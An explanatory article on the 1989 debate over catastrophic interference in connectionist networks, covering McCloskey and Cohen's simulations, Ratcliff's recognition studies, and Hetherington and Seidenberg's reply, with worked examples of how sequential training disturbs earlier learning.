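# The 1989 debate over catastrophic interference in connectionist networks, and how later work settled it

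## How a connectionist network learns, and why new learning disturbs old

Catastrophic interference is the abrupt and nearly complete loss of earlier learning that can occur when an artificial neural network learns something new. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen reported it in 1989. They trained a small network on one set of facts and then on a second, and found that it lost the first set almost immediately. They argued that such networks were therefore doubtful models of human memory. The same year, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg reproduced the loss but disputed its meaning. They argued that the training schedule was unlike anything people experience, and that the network had lost less than its test scores suggested. Researchers have studied the problem ever since, usually under the name catastrophic forgetting, and from 2013 onwards mostly because it also affects the much larger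 networks of modern AI.

The 1989 debate was about connectionist networks, the 1980s term for artificial neural networks used as models of the mind. Many authors also called them parallel distributed processing (PDP) models. Most of the disagreement between the two sides stemmed from how such networks learn.

### Units, weights and error

A connectionist network consists of units joined by connections. Each unit has a number called its activation, and each connection has a number called its weight, which may be positive or negative. *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence* (McClelland, 1988) gives the usual rule for computing a unit's activation, which is to multiply the activation of every unit that feeds it by the weight on the connection between them, add the products, and pass the sum through a function, often an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. A conventional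 program might store what it knows about the word "the" in its own row of a table, but a connectionist network stores its lasting knowledge in the weights, so learning a fact means changing them.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. The usual one takes the difference between the actual output y and the target d, squares it, and adds up the squares over all output units and all items:

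E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

Gradient descent calculates, for each weight, how E would change if that weight rose slightly, then moves the weight a small distance in the direction that lowers E. This is easy when the input units connect directly to the output units, but harder when the network has a hidden layer, a set of units between input and output, because the task specifies no target for those units. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave a general method, called backpropagation. A forward pass computes the activation of every unit from the input upwards. A backward pass then starts from the errors at the output and applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer, to find how much each weight contributed to those errors.

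One of their demonstrations used two family trees, one English and one Italian, with 24 people in all. The input was a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has-aunt", and the network had to output the aunt. It had only six hidden units to encode the first person. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one of these units mainly separated the English from the Italians and another tracked a person's generation, although the input marked neither nationality nor generation. The network also got the four facts it had not been trained on right.

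The hidden layer had learned a distributed representation, in which each item activates many units and each unit serves many items. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, call the alternative, with one unit for each thing, a local representation. Local representations are easier to understand, but distributed ones generalise better, because what the network learns about an English father immediately applies to his Italian counterpart. However, no fact has its own weights, so changing the weights for one fact can alter the network's output for others.

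In the family-tree experiment this did no harm, because Rumelhart and colleagues added up the error over all 100 facts before each change to the weights, so every fact influenced every change. Training with all the items mixed together throughout is called concurrent, or interleaved, training. In sequential training, items or tasks arrive one after another, and the schedule is strictly blocked if the earlier ones never come back. An epoch is one pass through the set currently in use, which is the full set in concurrent training and only the newest block in strictly blocked training.

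### Two items and three weights

A network small enough to work out by hand shows why the training schedule matters. It has three input units and one output unit, which adds up its weighted inputs without applying an S-shaped curve. Item 1 is the input (1, 1, 0) with target 1, and item 2 is (0, 1, 1) with target 0, so they share the middle input unit. The starting weights are (0.5, 0.5, 0). They are perfect for item 1, since 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but for item 2 they give 0.5 instead of 0.

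The network is then trained on item 2 alone. For a linear unit, gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the error multiplied by the input on that connection. The first weight has an input of 0, so it does not change. The other two fall by equal amounts, and the error disappears when each has fallen by 0.25. The weights are then (0.5, 0.25, −0.25). Taking one large step or a hundred small ones gives the same result, because every step points in the same direction. The output for item 2 is now correct, but the output for item 1 is now 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, although item 1 played no part in the training.

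The size of the damage follows a simple rule. Write **a** for the input of item 1 and **b** for the input of item 2. Then

change in output for item 1 = −(error on item 2) × (**a**·**b**) / (**b**·**b**)

With inputs of 0 and 1, **a**·**b** is the number of input units active in both items, here 1, and **b**·**b** is the number active in item 2, here 2. Half of the 0.5 correction therefore carries over to item 1, changing its output by 0.25. For a given error on a given new item, the damage is proportional to the overlap. If item 2 had been (0, 0, 1), sharing no active unit with item 1, no amount of training on it could have changed the output for item 1, whatever item 2's target. If item 2 had been (1, 1, 0), identical to item 1 but still with target 0, the whole correction would have carried over, taking the weights to (0, 0, 0) and the output for item 1 from 1 to 0.

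In that last case the two items contradict each other, and no weights could satisfy both. The original pair is different. It asks only that the first two weights sum to 1 and the last two sum to 0, and the weights (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) do exactly that. The unit reaches them if training goes back and forth between the items:

| Step | Weights | Output for item 1 (target 1) | Output for item 2 (target 0) |
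|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Correct item 2 | (0.5, 0.25, −0.25) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Correct item 1 | (0.625, 0.375, −0.25) | 1 | 0.125 |
| Correct item 2 | (0.625, 0.3125, −0.3125) | 0.9375 | 0 |
| Correct item 1 | (0.656, 0.344, −0.3125) | 1 | 0.031 |
| Limit | (2/3, 1/3, −1/3) | 1 | 0 |

Each correction still disturbs the other item, but only half as much as the correction before it. Three weights were always enough for two items, so the unit lost item 1 because of the order of training, not a lack of capacity.

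Hinton (1989) explains in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, a survey of the field, that the same holds for larger networks without a hidden layer. If the input patterns are orthogonal (**a**·**b** = 0 for every pair), the associations do not interfere. If they are only linearly independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights still produces the correct output for every input, but the network has to find it by repetition. According to Hinton, adding a single new association then requires many sweeps through the entire set.

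A loss of a quarter is small, but it grows as new items are added. If we add a third item, (1, 0, 1) with target 0, and train on items 2 and 3 until both are right, the output for item 1 settles at 2/3, even though some weights would give the right output for all three. The example shows how interference arises, but we can learn little from it about how bad interference gets in a network with a hidden layer. There, the overlap between two items depends on which hidden units they activate, so training can change it even when the inputs stay the same. Much of the research of the early 1990s focused on this overlap.

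### What researchers knew before 1989

The general problem was already known in 1989 as the stability-plasticity dilemma. Grossberg (1984), in *Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory*, asked how a learning system can change quickly when its surroundings require it, yet stay stable through fluctuations that don't affect its success. He described the goal as "stability without rigidity and adaptability without chaos". One of his examples was reaching for a visible object. An adult's hand-eye coordination seems fixed, but it adapts rapidly when the person puts on prisms that invert the view. Since memory can change that fast when needed, something must prevent it from doing so all the time.

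Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, proposed a network designed around the dilemma. One subsystem holds the learned categories. When an input fits none of them well enough, a second subsystem resets the first and starts a search that can end in a new category, so a novel pattern does not have to overwrite a familiar one. They argued that the first subsystem alone would be either too rigid to form new categories or so unstable that it kept recoding the old ones. But the network forms its own categories, so it did not solve the problem for researchers training networks to given targets by backpropagation, which by then attracted the most interest.

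Sutton (1986) warned in *Two Problems With Backpropagation and Other Steepest-Descent Learning Procedures For Networks* that gradient descent makes its largest changes to the weights that most affect the output, which tend to belong to the units the network already relies on. He imagined an output unit fed by three hidden units, A, B and C, through weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. The large weight on C suggests that C detects something useful, but it also means that a change in C's incoming weights has ten times the effect of the same change at B, and a hundred times the effect at A. So when the network learns new patterns, gradient descent changes C the most and leaves the nearly idle A almost untouched. Sutton wanted new features to develop from unused units instead. At the least, he thought, a network could reduce the weight leading out of C and keep the feature itself intact in case it was needed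 again. He offered no finished alternative but suggested some directions to try, including a separate learning rate for each weight.

Sutton's argument implies that interference could be worse in a network with a hidden layer than the linear example suggests, because new learning first changes the features that old learning depends on. But he argued from the mathematics and did not measure how much old learning a trained network loses.

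Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, looked for a way to undo the damage that new learning does to old memories. They gave every connection two weights that add together. The slow weight changes gradually and holds long-term knowledge. The fast weight changes quickly and decays towards zero, in their simulation by 1 per cent after every update. Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and it learned 100 random associations perfectly over 1,300 sweeps. They then trained it on 5 new associations alone for 400 sweeps, and afterwards retrained it on only some of the original 100. Early in the retraining, the old associations they left out improved nearly as much as the ones they retrained, even when they retrained just 10. The fast weights had temporarily cancelled the changes that the new learning had made to the slow weights,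 and the new associations would come back once the fast weights decayed.

The effect comes from the same overlap that causes interference, and it does not depend on having two kinds of weight. Because each association is spread over many connections, retraining on a few associations pushes all the weights back towards their former values. Hinton and Plaut analysed this in a linear unit whose weights had been moved away from a perfect solution by random noise. For random inputs of 0s and 1s, retraining on one association improves another, on average, by a quarter of what direct retraining would achieve. These improvements add up, so when 50 out of 100 associations are retrained, each of the other 50 initially improves by about 94 per cent as much as the retrained ones. The benefit disappears when the inputs are orthogonal, as does the interference.

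So a network that gives wrong answers on old material may still hold most of what it needs to get them right. This matters to the 1989 debate because a test score alone cannot show whether old learning has been erased or is still stored in the weights. But the experiment was a mild test, with five new associations against a hundred old ones, and the mathematics assumes that the weights have moved in a random direction, whereas new learning moves them in a particular one. In the three-weight example, every step of training on item 2 moved the weights along (0, 1, 1).

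Hinton and Plaut described the ordinary effect of new learning as "some degradation of the old associations". McCloskey and Cohen later objected to this sort of wording. They agreed that everyone in the field knew of the interference, but complained that people wrote about it as though it were mild or easy to avoid. The dispute was about how severe it was, and under what conditions.

### Why psychologists cared

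When a network forgets, an engineer can mix the old training data in with the new. A psychological theory of memory can't rely on this remedy, because people mostly learn one thing after another and don't go back over everything they have ever learned each time they learn something else.

Connectionist networks were, among other things, theories of memory. *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information* (McClelland and Rumelhart, 1985) presented one as a model of how people store both particular experiences and general knowledge. The two PDP volumes of 1986 extended the approach to much of the rest of cognition. Their opening chapter, *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton, began with the question of what makes people smarter than machines. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that backpropagation in its existing form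 was not a plausible model of how brains learn. A network trained by it might still learn and forget the way a person does, and psychologists judged the models on whether they did.

The models were already under attack by 1989. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They said that a system that manipulates symbols by rules guarantees this, but that a connectionist network does not unless it implements such a system, in which case the explanation lies in the symbols. McClelland responded to the charge that networks are "mere implementation" in an article the same year. He granted that describing the mind in terms of larger parts and steps is often useful, but held that a full account of its mechanisms would have to go down to the units and connections.

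Steven Pinker and Alan Prince criticized a network that Rumelhart and McClelland had trained to produce the past tense of English verbs without explicit rules. Bechtel (2002), in *Connectionism and the mind*, divides their objections into linguistic and behavioural ones, and asks whether the faults belong to this one model or to PDP networks in general. Joel Lachter and Thomas Bever argued that when such models succeeded, it was because their makers had built linguistic structure into the coding of the inputs and outputs.

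These critics were mostly concerned with what a network can represent and how much its designers had built in beforehand. Interference was an awkward addition to their objections because it concerned learning, which was supposed to be the networks' strength. McClelland found the framework attractive partly because small adjustments to weights could capture how gradually people learn many tasks. In the same article, he observed that a network's environment plays a crucial part in what it learns from experience. A modeller's assumptions about that experience, including the order in which items arrive, are therefore part of the model and often determine whether it succeeds. Anyone who found that a network forgot after training on a strictly blocked schedule still had to show that the schedule resembled the way people learn.

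## The claim of 1989 and 1990: sequential training erases earlier learning

McCloskey and Cohen's chapter, *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), reports several simulations. In the best known, they trained a network on simple addition. Children usually learn easy sums before hard ones, and learning 2 + 7 doesn't normally make a child forget 1 + 7. McCloskey and Cohen tested whether the same is true of a network that learns by backpropagation.

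### Ones, then twos

Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, describe the network in detail because they rebuilt it for their reply. It had 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units, with every unit in one layer connected to every unit in the next. Twelve input units represented the first number in the problem, twelve represented the second, and four represented the operation (+, −, × or ÷). Twelve output units represented the tens digit of the answer, and twelve represented the ones digit.

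Each digit switched on three neighbouring units out of its twelve. The digit 0 used units 1 to 3, the digit 1 used units 2 to 4, and so on up to 9, which used units 10 to 12. Digits that differed by one therefore shared two units, those that differed by two shared one, and those further apart shared none.

This code gives neighbouring numbers similar patterns, which helps a network generalise from one sum to the next. It also gives almost the same input pattern to sums that McCloskey and Cohen taught in succession. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 4 each switch on seven units, three for each number and one for the plus sign, and six of the seven are the same. By the rule from the three-weight example, correcting a linear unit's output for 2 + 4 would change its output for 1 + 4 by six-sevenths as much if the network had no hidden layer. A hidden layer can learn to represent the two sums differently,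 but training on the ones sums alone does little to make it do so.

McCloskey and Cohen first checked that the network could learn the task. They drew sums at random from the whole table for the digits 1 to 9, so that 1 + 3 might come just before 2 + 9, and the network learned all of them. It learned the multiplication table in the same way. Some set of weights therefore gave the right answer to every sum, so a lack of capacity could not explain the later failures.

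For the sequential version, they split off two sets of facts. The "ones" were the 17 facts from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. The "twos" were the 17 facts in which at least one of the numbers is 2. They trained the network on the ones until every output unit was within 0.1 of its target, which took about 35 epochs. Then they trained it on the twos alone while continuing to test it on the ones. The network learned the twos easily, but its score on the ones fell from 100 per cent to 57 per cent after one pass through the twos, and to 30 per cent after a second.

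Two facts, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, belonged to both sets, so the network was trained on them throughout, with the same answer. It still got them badly wrong too during the first passes through the twos, because the corrections for the other fifteen facts temporarily disrupted them.

### What counts as a right answer

The size of the collapse depends partly on which of McCloskey and Cohen's two scoring criteria is used. The strict one required all 24 output units to be within 0.1 of their targets, and also determined when training on a set could stop. The lenient one, which they called "best match", counted an output as correct if it was closer to the pattern for the right answer than to the pattern for any other possible answer.

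The sum 1 + 4 shows how much the two tests differ. The right answer is 05, and its pattern differs from the pattern for 06 in only two units. One should be on (target 0.9) but is off for 06, and the other should be off (target 0.1) but is on for 06. An output that exactly matches the pattern for 06 is wrong by 0.8 on each unit, so its summed squared error is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. Best match switches from 5 to 6 at the halfway point, where both units are at 0.5 and the error is 0.32. An output can fail the strict test by a wide margin and still count as correct by best match. A network fails on best match when its output is closer to the pattern for another number than to the pattern for the right one.

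The scores of 57 and 30 per cent appear to be best-match scores, since Hetherington and Seidenberg's replication used that criterion and produced similar scores. In another set of published figures, accuracy on the ones falls to 20 per cent within five passes through the twos, to 1 per cent after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. The two sets probably come from different points on the same falling curve, since Hetherington and Seidenberg got 54 per cent after one pass and 18 per cent after five. However, their network still got about one answer in eight right after forty passes, so accuracy may not fall to zero in every run, and McCloskey and Cohen averaged over only two runs. According to some later descriptions, the test required every output unit to be within 0.5 of its target, which is often a stricter standard than best match and could explain part of the difference at the bottom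 of the curve.

The network still did badly on the ones facts. McCloskey and Cohen noted that its output for a ones fact often resembled the pattern for a wrong number more than the pattern for the right one. The replication suggests that the wrong number may have been one too high. Its mean error on the ones facts after five passes was 1.41, slightly more than the 1.28 that an answer one too high would produce. We would expect such answers if the network treated 1 + 4 as 2 + 4.

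Later work on the same problem shows that the result is easy to reproduce but not inevitable. *Exploring a Cognitive Architecture for Learning Arithmetic Equations* (2024) trained a small model on the addition table for 1 and then on the table for 2, and its error on the table for 1 rose from 0 to 100 per cent. *Model architecture can transform catastrophic forgetting into positive transfer* (2021) trained a network of a different design for 2,000 steps on the ones and then 2,000 on the twos, and found no forgetting. Training on the ones had already lowered the network's error on the twos, and its error on the ones kept falling during training on the twos. Addition follows a rule that covers both sets, so a network that learns the rule can learn the second set without losing the first. McCloskey and Cohen's network evidently hadn't learned the rule from 17 examples.

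### Two lists of words

McCloskey and Cohen had no human forgetting curve to compare with their addition simulation, and their comparison with children rested on an intuition about how children learn arithmetic. For a direct comparison, they turned to an experiment that Barnes and Underwood published in 1959.

McLaren (1993), in *APECS*, describes how people learned eight pairs of nonsense syllables and adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", until they could give every adjective correctly. They then learned to pair the same syllables with new adjectives, such as "dax" with "keen", until they got more than 90 per cent right. Psychologists call this an A–B, A–C design because the cue stays the same while the response changes. When Barnes and Underwood asked for the original adjectives, people could recall about half of them. Control groups suggested that the passage of time alone did not explain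 the loss.

People gradually recalled less of the first list as they practised the second. More recent work with the same design, such as *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, also finds this gradual decline.

This is ordinary retroactive interference. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* explains that researchers usually measure it against control pairs. Some cues get a new response in the second list, while other pairs from the first list have no counterpart in the second, and the interference is the amount by which recall is worse for the changed pairs. Nobody doubted that people show it, so McCloskey and Cohen distinguished "the mere occurrence of interference", which a model of human memory should reproduce, from catastrophic interference, which it should not. They objected to how much the networks forgot, and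 Barnes and Underwood's experiment provided a human figure for comparison.

After the second list, "dax" has two right answers, so the syllable alone cannot determine the output. McCloskey and Cohen therefore added input units for context, with one pattern for list 1 and another for list 2. The network had to produce "regal" for "dax" with the list 1 context and "keen" with the list 2 context. When they mixed the two lists together, the network learned every pair.

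When they trained the network on list 1 and then on list 2, it lost almost all of list 1, while people still remembered about half after the same amount of list 2 training. Given "dax" and the list 1 context, the network tended to produce the list 2 adjective. McLaren reports that even minimal training on list 2 had this effect. The result was the same whether the syllables, adjectives and contexts each had a single unit or a distributed pattern.

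### Why the context units did not help

The context units failed to keep the two lists apart, and a small calculation with the three-weight example shows why. Its three inputs can stand for the list 1 context, the syllable "dax" and the list 2 context, and its output can be the unit for "regal". With one pair in each list, training on list 2 lowers the correct output for list 1 only from 1 to 0.75.

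With eight pairs in each list the loss is much larger. The list 1 context now accompanies all eight adjectives, so it says almost nothing about which of them is right. Suppose that the linear unit for "regal" starts with weights of zero and trains on list 1 until it makes no errors. Its weight from "dax" ends at 8/9, and its weight from the list 1 context at only 1/9. Nearly everything it has learned lies on the connection from "dax", and list 2 requires "dax" to stop producing "regal". After training on list 2, the input of "dax" with the list 1 context gives these outputs:

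| Output unit | After list 1 | After list 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "regal" (correct for list 1) | 1 | 0.12 |
| "keen" (correct for list 2) | 0 | 0.89 |

For lists of n pairs, the correct output falls to 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 1)², which is 0.75 for a single pair and 0.12 for eight. Extra context units hardly change this. With eight pairs per list, the final output for "regal" can't exceed 1/8 however many context units mark each list, because each unit is still paired with all eight adjectives.

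With two or more pairs per list, no set of weights lets a linear unit reproduce both lists exactly, because "regal" depends on the combination of "dax" and list 1, and a linear unit can only add their separate contributions. A hidden layer removes this limit. McLaren sketches a solution in which a hidden unit has a negative bias, so that it stays off unless the syllable and the context are both present, and then switches on "regal". This unit would stay off when "dax" appeared with list 2, so training on list 2 would not change it.

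McCloskey and Cohen's network could reach a solution that worked for both lists, since it got every pair right when they mixed the lists. Training on list 1 alone doesn't lead to that solution, because at that stage "dax" by itself is enough to predict "regal". McLaren repeated the experiment with only two pairs per list, using a somewhat modified form of backpropagation, and found the same thing. The network had to suppress the list 1 adjectives to learn list 2, and afterwards it failed on list 1 even when scored by best match.

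### Five attempts at a remedy

McCloskey and Cohen then varied the number of hidden units and the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight change. They also trained the network on the first list well past the point of mastery, froze some of its weights before the second list, and replaced the targets of 0.1 and 0.9 with 0 and 1. None of these changes reduced the interference to anything like the human level.

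Adding hidden units doesn't give a network separate room for new material, because backpropagation doesn't reserve the spare units for new items. Murre (1992), in *The Effects of Pattern Presentation on Interference in Backpropagation Networks*, points out that roughly half of the hidden layer is normally active for any pattern, so two items overlap about as much in a large layer as in a small one. In his simulations, raising the number of hidden units from 5 to 20 made recall slightly worse, if anything. Hetherington and Seidenberg likewise got essentially the same results for addition with 13, 25 and 50 hidden units.

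McCloskey and Cohen used a learning rate of 0.25 for the addition network and considered that conservative, although a standard handbook's rule of thumb, one divided by the number of input units, would have given about 0.036. The rate was a plausible cause of the forgetting, because large steps might do needless damage. A lower rate does slow the loss of old material with each pass, but it also slows the learning of new material, so the network needs more passes to master the second list. In the three-weight example, one large step and a hundred small ones arrived at exactly the same weights.

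Overtraining has a similar limit. Once the outputs are close to their targets, the error is close to zero, and since the size of each weight change depends on the error, further practice changes the weights very little. In the replication of the addition task, for example, the network had all the ones problems right after 15 passes and kept practising them until the fortieth, but its performance on them still collapsed when training on the twos began.

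Freezing weights protects only the frozen ones. An old answer can still go wrong through the connections that remain free, which have to absorb all of the new learning. With targets of 0 and 1, the error never quite disappears and the weights keep growing, because a unit with an S-shaped curve approaches those values but never reaches them. Large weights push units towards the flat ends of the curve, where gradient descent moves them only slowly, but this did not make old learning usefully more stable.

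All five are adjustments to a standard network trained on the same strictly blocked schedule. Their failure shows that McCloskey and Cohen's result was not due to an unlucky choice of settings. We can infer little from it about networks that keep their hidden representations separate, or about schedules that repeat some old items.

### Ratcliff's recognition experiments

Roger Ratcliff approached the problem through a different kind of memory, recognition. In a recognition experiment, people study a series of items and later judge whether a given item was among them. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), he tested whether networks trained by backpropagation could reproduce what psychologists know about such judgements.

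Most of the networks were variants of an encoder, which learns to reproduce its input at its output through a hidden layer. The modeller tests an item by presenting it and measuring how closely the output matches it. A network that recognises the items it was trained on should reproduce them more accurately than new items.

This task is easier than the word lists in one way, because learning to reproduce one item doesn't contradict reproducing another, as learning "dax" with "keen" contradicts what the network has learned about "dax". Ratcliff still found that the networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as they studied new ones. A single learning trial with new material was enough to cause a significant loss. When he presented an old item after the network had studied newer ones, the output was often a blend of the old item and a more recent one.

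Ratcliff also found that in larger networks, items studied in groups (A and B together, then C and D) were remembered better than items studied one at a time, but the forgetting was still large. Adding hidden units did not reduce it. Murre later ran a similar comparison using an encoder with eight input units, five hidden units and eight output units. It learned ten random patterns one at a time. Each was trained until the output was almost perfectly aligned with the target (a cosine above 0.99) and was not shown again. Averaged over 100 repetitions, the network then reproduced the patterns less well than it had before training. When he trained it on five patterns together and then on the other five, the loss was smaller but still considerable.

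All of Murre's patterns were made of positive numbers, so even an untrained network produced outputs with an average cosine of 0.863. A score shows retention only if it is higher than that baseline.

The other result in Ratcliff's paper concerns discrimination, the ability to tell studied items from new ones. According to McClelland and Chappell's *Familiarity Breeds Differentiation* (1998), people who see items repeatedly become better both at identifying them and at rejecting items they have not seen. In Ratcliff's networks, discrimination either fell as learning went on or rose at some stages and fell at others.

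The way an encoder learns probably explains this. A network can reproduce its studied items by learning what is particular to them or by moving towards copying any input. Copying reduces the error on every studied item, so gradient descent can push the network towards it. Further training may therefore also improve how well the network reproduces items it has never seen. A network that copied perfectly would reproduce new items as accurately as studied ones, so it could not tell them apart.

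Ratcliff tried to fix this too, by adding response nodes, output units meant to signal whether an item was old or new, but they came on for every item. Adding a context pattern to the input did not improve discrimination either.

Ratcliff's study also raised a separate problem, discrimination between old and new items, which fixing the forgetting would not automatically fix. Forgetting makes old items look new, but a network can also copy new items, which makes them look old. Training on more and more material to reduce the forgetting could make this copying worse. People avoid both errors well enough to get better at recognition with practice.

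### From networks to human memory

McCloskey and Cohen concluded that at least some interference occurs whenever new learning alters weights that old learning depends on, and that the disruption grows with the amount of new learning. They also concluded that, in the backpropagation networks they tested, the interference was catastrophic under sequential training but not under concurrent training. The first conclusion is the most general and was already widely accepted. The severity of the interference is an empirical finding about particular networks, materials and training schedules.

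Extending this claim to human memory requires two more premises, that people keep much of what they learn in sequence without constantly going back to it, and that the networks cannot. If both are true, either way of training the network departs from the human case. With concurrent training, it retains what people retain, but only because it gets experience that people don't have, while with sequential training its experience is closer to theirs but it forgets in a way that they do not. This is the strongest form of the 1989 argument, and showing that the networks work well under concurrent training doesn't answer it, because that point is already conceded.

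McCloskey and Cohen worded their conclusion cautiously. They wrote that "this sort of disruption would appear to be a significant problem" for anyone who wants to use these networks as models of human learning and memory. They thought the networks might be unable to simulate basic aspects of human performance under realistic conditions. Ratcliff's conclusions were narrower and rested on a more systematic search. He tested a family of multilayer networks on one kind of memory task, and argued that how people learn and forget in that task constrains which models are viable.

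Later writers have often stated the point more broadly than either original work did. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review that credits both, says that artificial deep neural networks "almost completely lack this ability to learn continually". The simulations of 1989 and 1990 could not have supported a claim about networks of that size.

The word-list simulation compares the network with measured human recall, but the addition simulation relies on assumptions about how children learn that McCloskey and Cohen did not test. The scores also measure only the network's outputs, and Hinton and Plaut's experiment had shown that a network can retain much of what it learned even when its answers are wrong. Poor recall need not mean erasure in people either. In some A–B, A–C experiments, interference was weaker a day or two after learning than immediately afterward, even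 though nobody had retaught the first list. A network of this kind cannot recover in this way, because its answers do not change until it is trained again.

The premise about schedules drew the quickest attack. Hetherington and Seidenberg objected that no school teaches all the ones and then all the twos without ever returning to the ones. This objection is good against the addition simulation but much weaker against the other two. Barnes and Underwood's volunteers learned one list and then another without going back, so a strictly blocked schedule was realistic. Hetherington and Seidenberg accepted that such a schedule was also realistic for recognition experiments, which present simple, unrelated items in strict sequence and too quickly for much rehearsal. They took Ratcliff's results to mean that backpropagation in multilayer networks could not explain this type of recognition memory,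 and asked whether other kinds of learning, including arithmetic, were similar enough for the same conclusion to apply.

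## The reply of 1989: blocked training exaggerates the problem

Hetherington and Seidenberg began by reproducing the result they wanted to dispute. They built the addition network to McCloskey and Cohen's specification and changed only the problem sets, splitting the two shared facts, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, between them so that the 16 ones and 16 twos had no problem in common. They trained the network on the ones and then on the twos, for 40 epochs each, and averaged the results over five runs.

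The number of correct answers on the ones fell again, from 16 to 8.6 after one epoch of training on the twos and to 2.8 after five. The mean error per problem rose about nineteenfold in the first epoch, from 0.038 to 0.734. Hetherington and Seidenberg had expected the number of hidden units to matter, because of earlier research on word reading and a reviewer's comment, but it did not.

So they accepted the finding but disputed both the claim that the wrong answers showed the network no longer knew the ones facts and the assumption that the blocked schedule resembled the way people learn.

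### Relearning the ones

To test whether the weights still retained anything about the ones, Hetherington and Seidenberg used a measure from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first experimental study of memory in 1885. Ebbinghaus measured how much faster people relearn forgotten material than they first learned it. If a list took ten repetitions to learn and six to relearn, the savings are 40 per cent, even if the person could not recall any of it in between.

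After training on the ones and then the twos, the network got 12.5 per cent of the ones right. Hetherington and Seidenberg then trained it for 40 epochs on 30 problems that mixed the ones with some new "threes", such as 3 + 5. If training on the twos had erased all the network's knowledge of the ones, it should have relearned them no faster than it learned the threes.

The network relearned the ones problems quickly, getting 86.3 per cent of them correct after three epochs and 97.5 per cent after five. Over the first 25 epochs, it made significantly fewer errors on the ones than on the threes. To check whether the ones were easier to learn, Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a new network on the mixed set from the start. They found no significant difference between the two kinds of problem.

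However, the fast recovery is not itself evidence that the network remembered the ones, because during the first five epochs it did about equally well on the threes, which it had never seen. Most of the jump from 12.5 to 97.5 per cent must therefore have come from something that helped with both, most likely general knowledge of addition, such as how to read the two digits and produce a two-digit answer. Memory for the ones could explain only the smaller advantage they showed during the longer period.

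Even that advantage might come from the training on the twos. The network in the control run started from random weights, whereas the network in the savings test had just trained on the twos for 40 epochs. That training might have left it in a state from which the ones are easier to learn than the threes. Training a network on the twos alone, and then on the mixed set, would have tested this.

Hetherington and Seidenberg also gave an example from a much larger network, Seidenberg and McClelland's model of reading aloud, which had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words from their spellings. After 250 epochs its error on TINT was 8.92, and its best-fitting answer was the correct pronunciation. They then trained it 20 times in a row on PINT, which looks like TINT but doesn't rhyme with it, and the error on TINT rose. Two more trials on TINT brought the error below its original level.

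This shows that a single word can be repaired with little training, but not that the model had retained it. Two trials on a word the model had never been trained on might also have reduced the error sharply, and Hetherington and Seidenberg did not make that comparison. They also gave no figures for how the two TINT trials affected PINT.

### A schedule that phases old problems out

If a few trials restore old knowledge, a training schedule with occasional reminders should prevent the collapse. Hetherington and Seidenberg tested this with a schedule that gradually introduced new problems and withdrew old ones. Each set now had 13 problems that appeared in no other set. The table shows how many times the network went through each set in each epoch.

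| Stage | Ones | Twos | Threes | Fours | Fives | Ones as a share of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 17% |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% |

Each stage lasted ten epochs. When the twos were added in stage 2, performance on the ones dipped slightly and recovered within a few epochs. The threes and fours caused similar dips, though the dip in stage 4 was noticeably smaller. In stage 5 Hetherington and Seidenberg dropped the ones from training, and the error on them began to rise, but slowly. Training on the other sets continued until epoch 75. By then the network had gone 35 epochs, or 2,730 presentations of other problems, without seeing the ones, and it still got 11.8 of the 13 right, or 91 per cent. In the blocked simulation, the network had lost more than four-fifths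 of its correct answers after 80 presentations of the twos.

The first four stages do little to answer McCloskey and Cohen, who had already reported that the network learns everything when the problems are mixed. Every epoch of those stages included the ones problems, and the network saw each of them 60 times, compared with 40 in the blocked simulation. Stage 5 is more important because the network kept old knowledge without practising it.

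But stage 5 was also an easy test. Only the fives were new, and five-sixths of the practice was on problems the network had already been learning for at least ten epochs. Practising familiar sums changes the weights very little, because the errors on them are already small. The digit 1 probably stayed in training too, because sums such as 2 + 1 and 3 + 1 seem to have belonged to the other sets. Although most answers were still right by best match, the mean error had reached 0.32, more than eight times its value after the initial training in the blocked simulation.

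It is also unclear whether the network was remembering the ones at all. By epoch 40 it had learned four sets of sums together, and it may have picked up enough of the rule of addition to work out 1 + 7 without having stored it. Hetherington and Seidenberg could have checked by withholding a few of the ones from the start and testing them at epoch 75. If the network had got those right too, its success on the rest would be better described as generalisation. This would not undermine their point about arithmetic, because a child who can still work out 1 + 7 has lost nothing that matters. But it would limit what can be concluded from the result about memory for facts that follow no rule.

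### How children learn sums

Hetherington and Seidenberg thought the overlapping schedule was closer to a classroom than either full mixing or strict blocks. They agreed with McCloskey and Cohen that full mixing was unrealistic, but considered strict blocks just as unrealistic. By their account, addition textbooks usually order problems by the size of the answer rather than by the numbers being added, and the sets of problems overlap considerably. In multiplication, practice sheets mix new problems with ones children have already seen.

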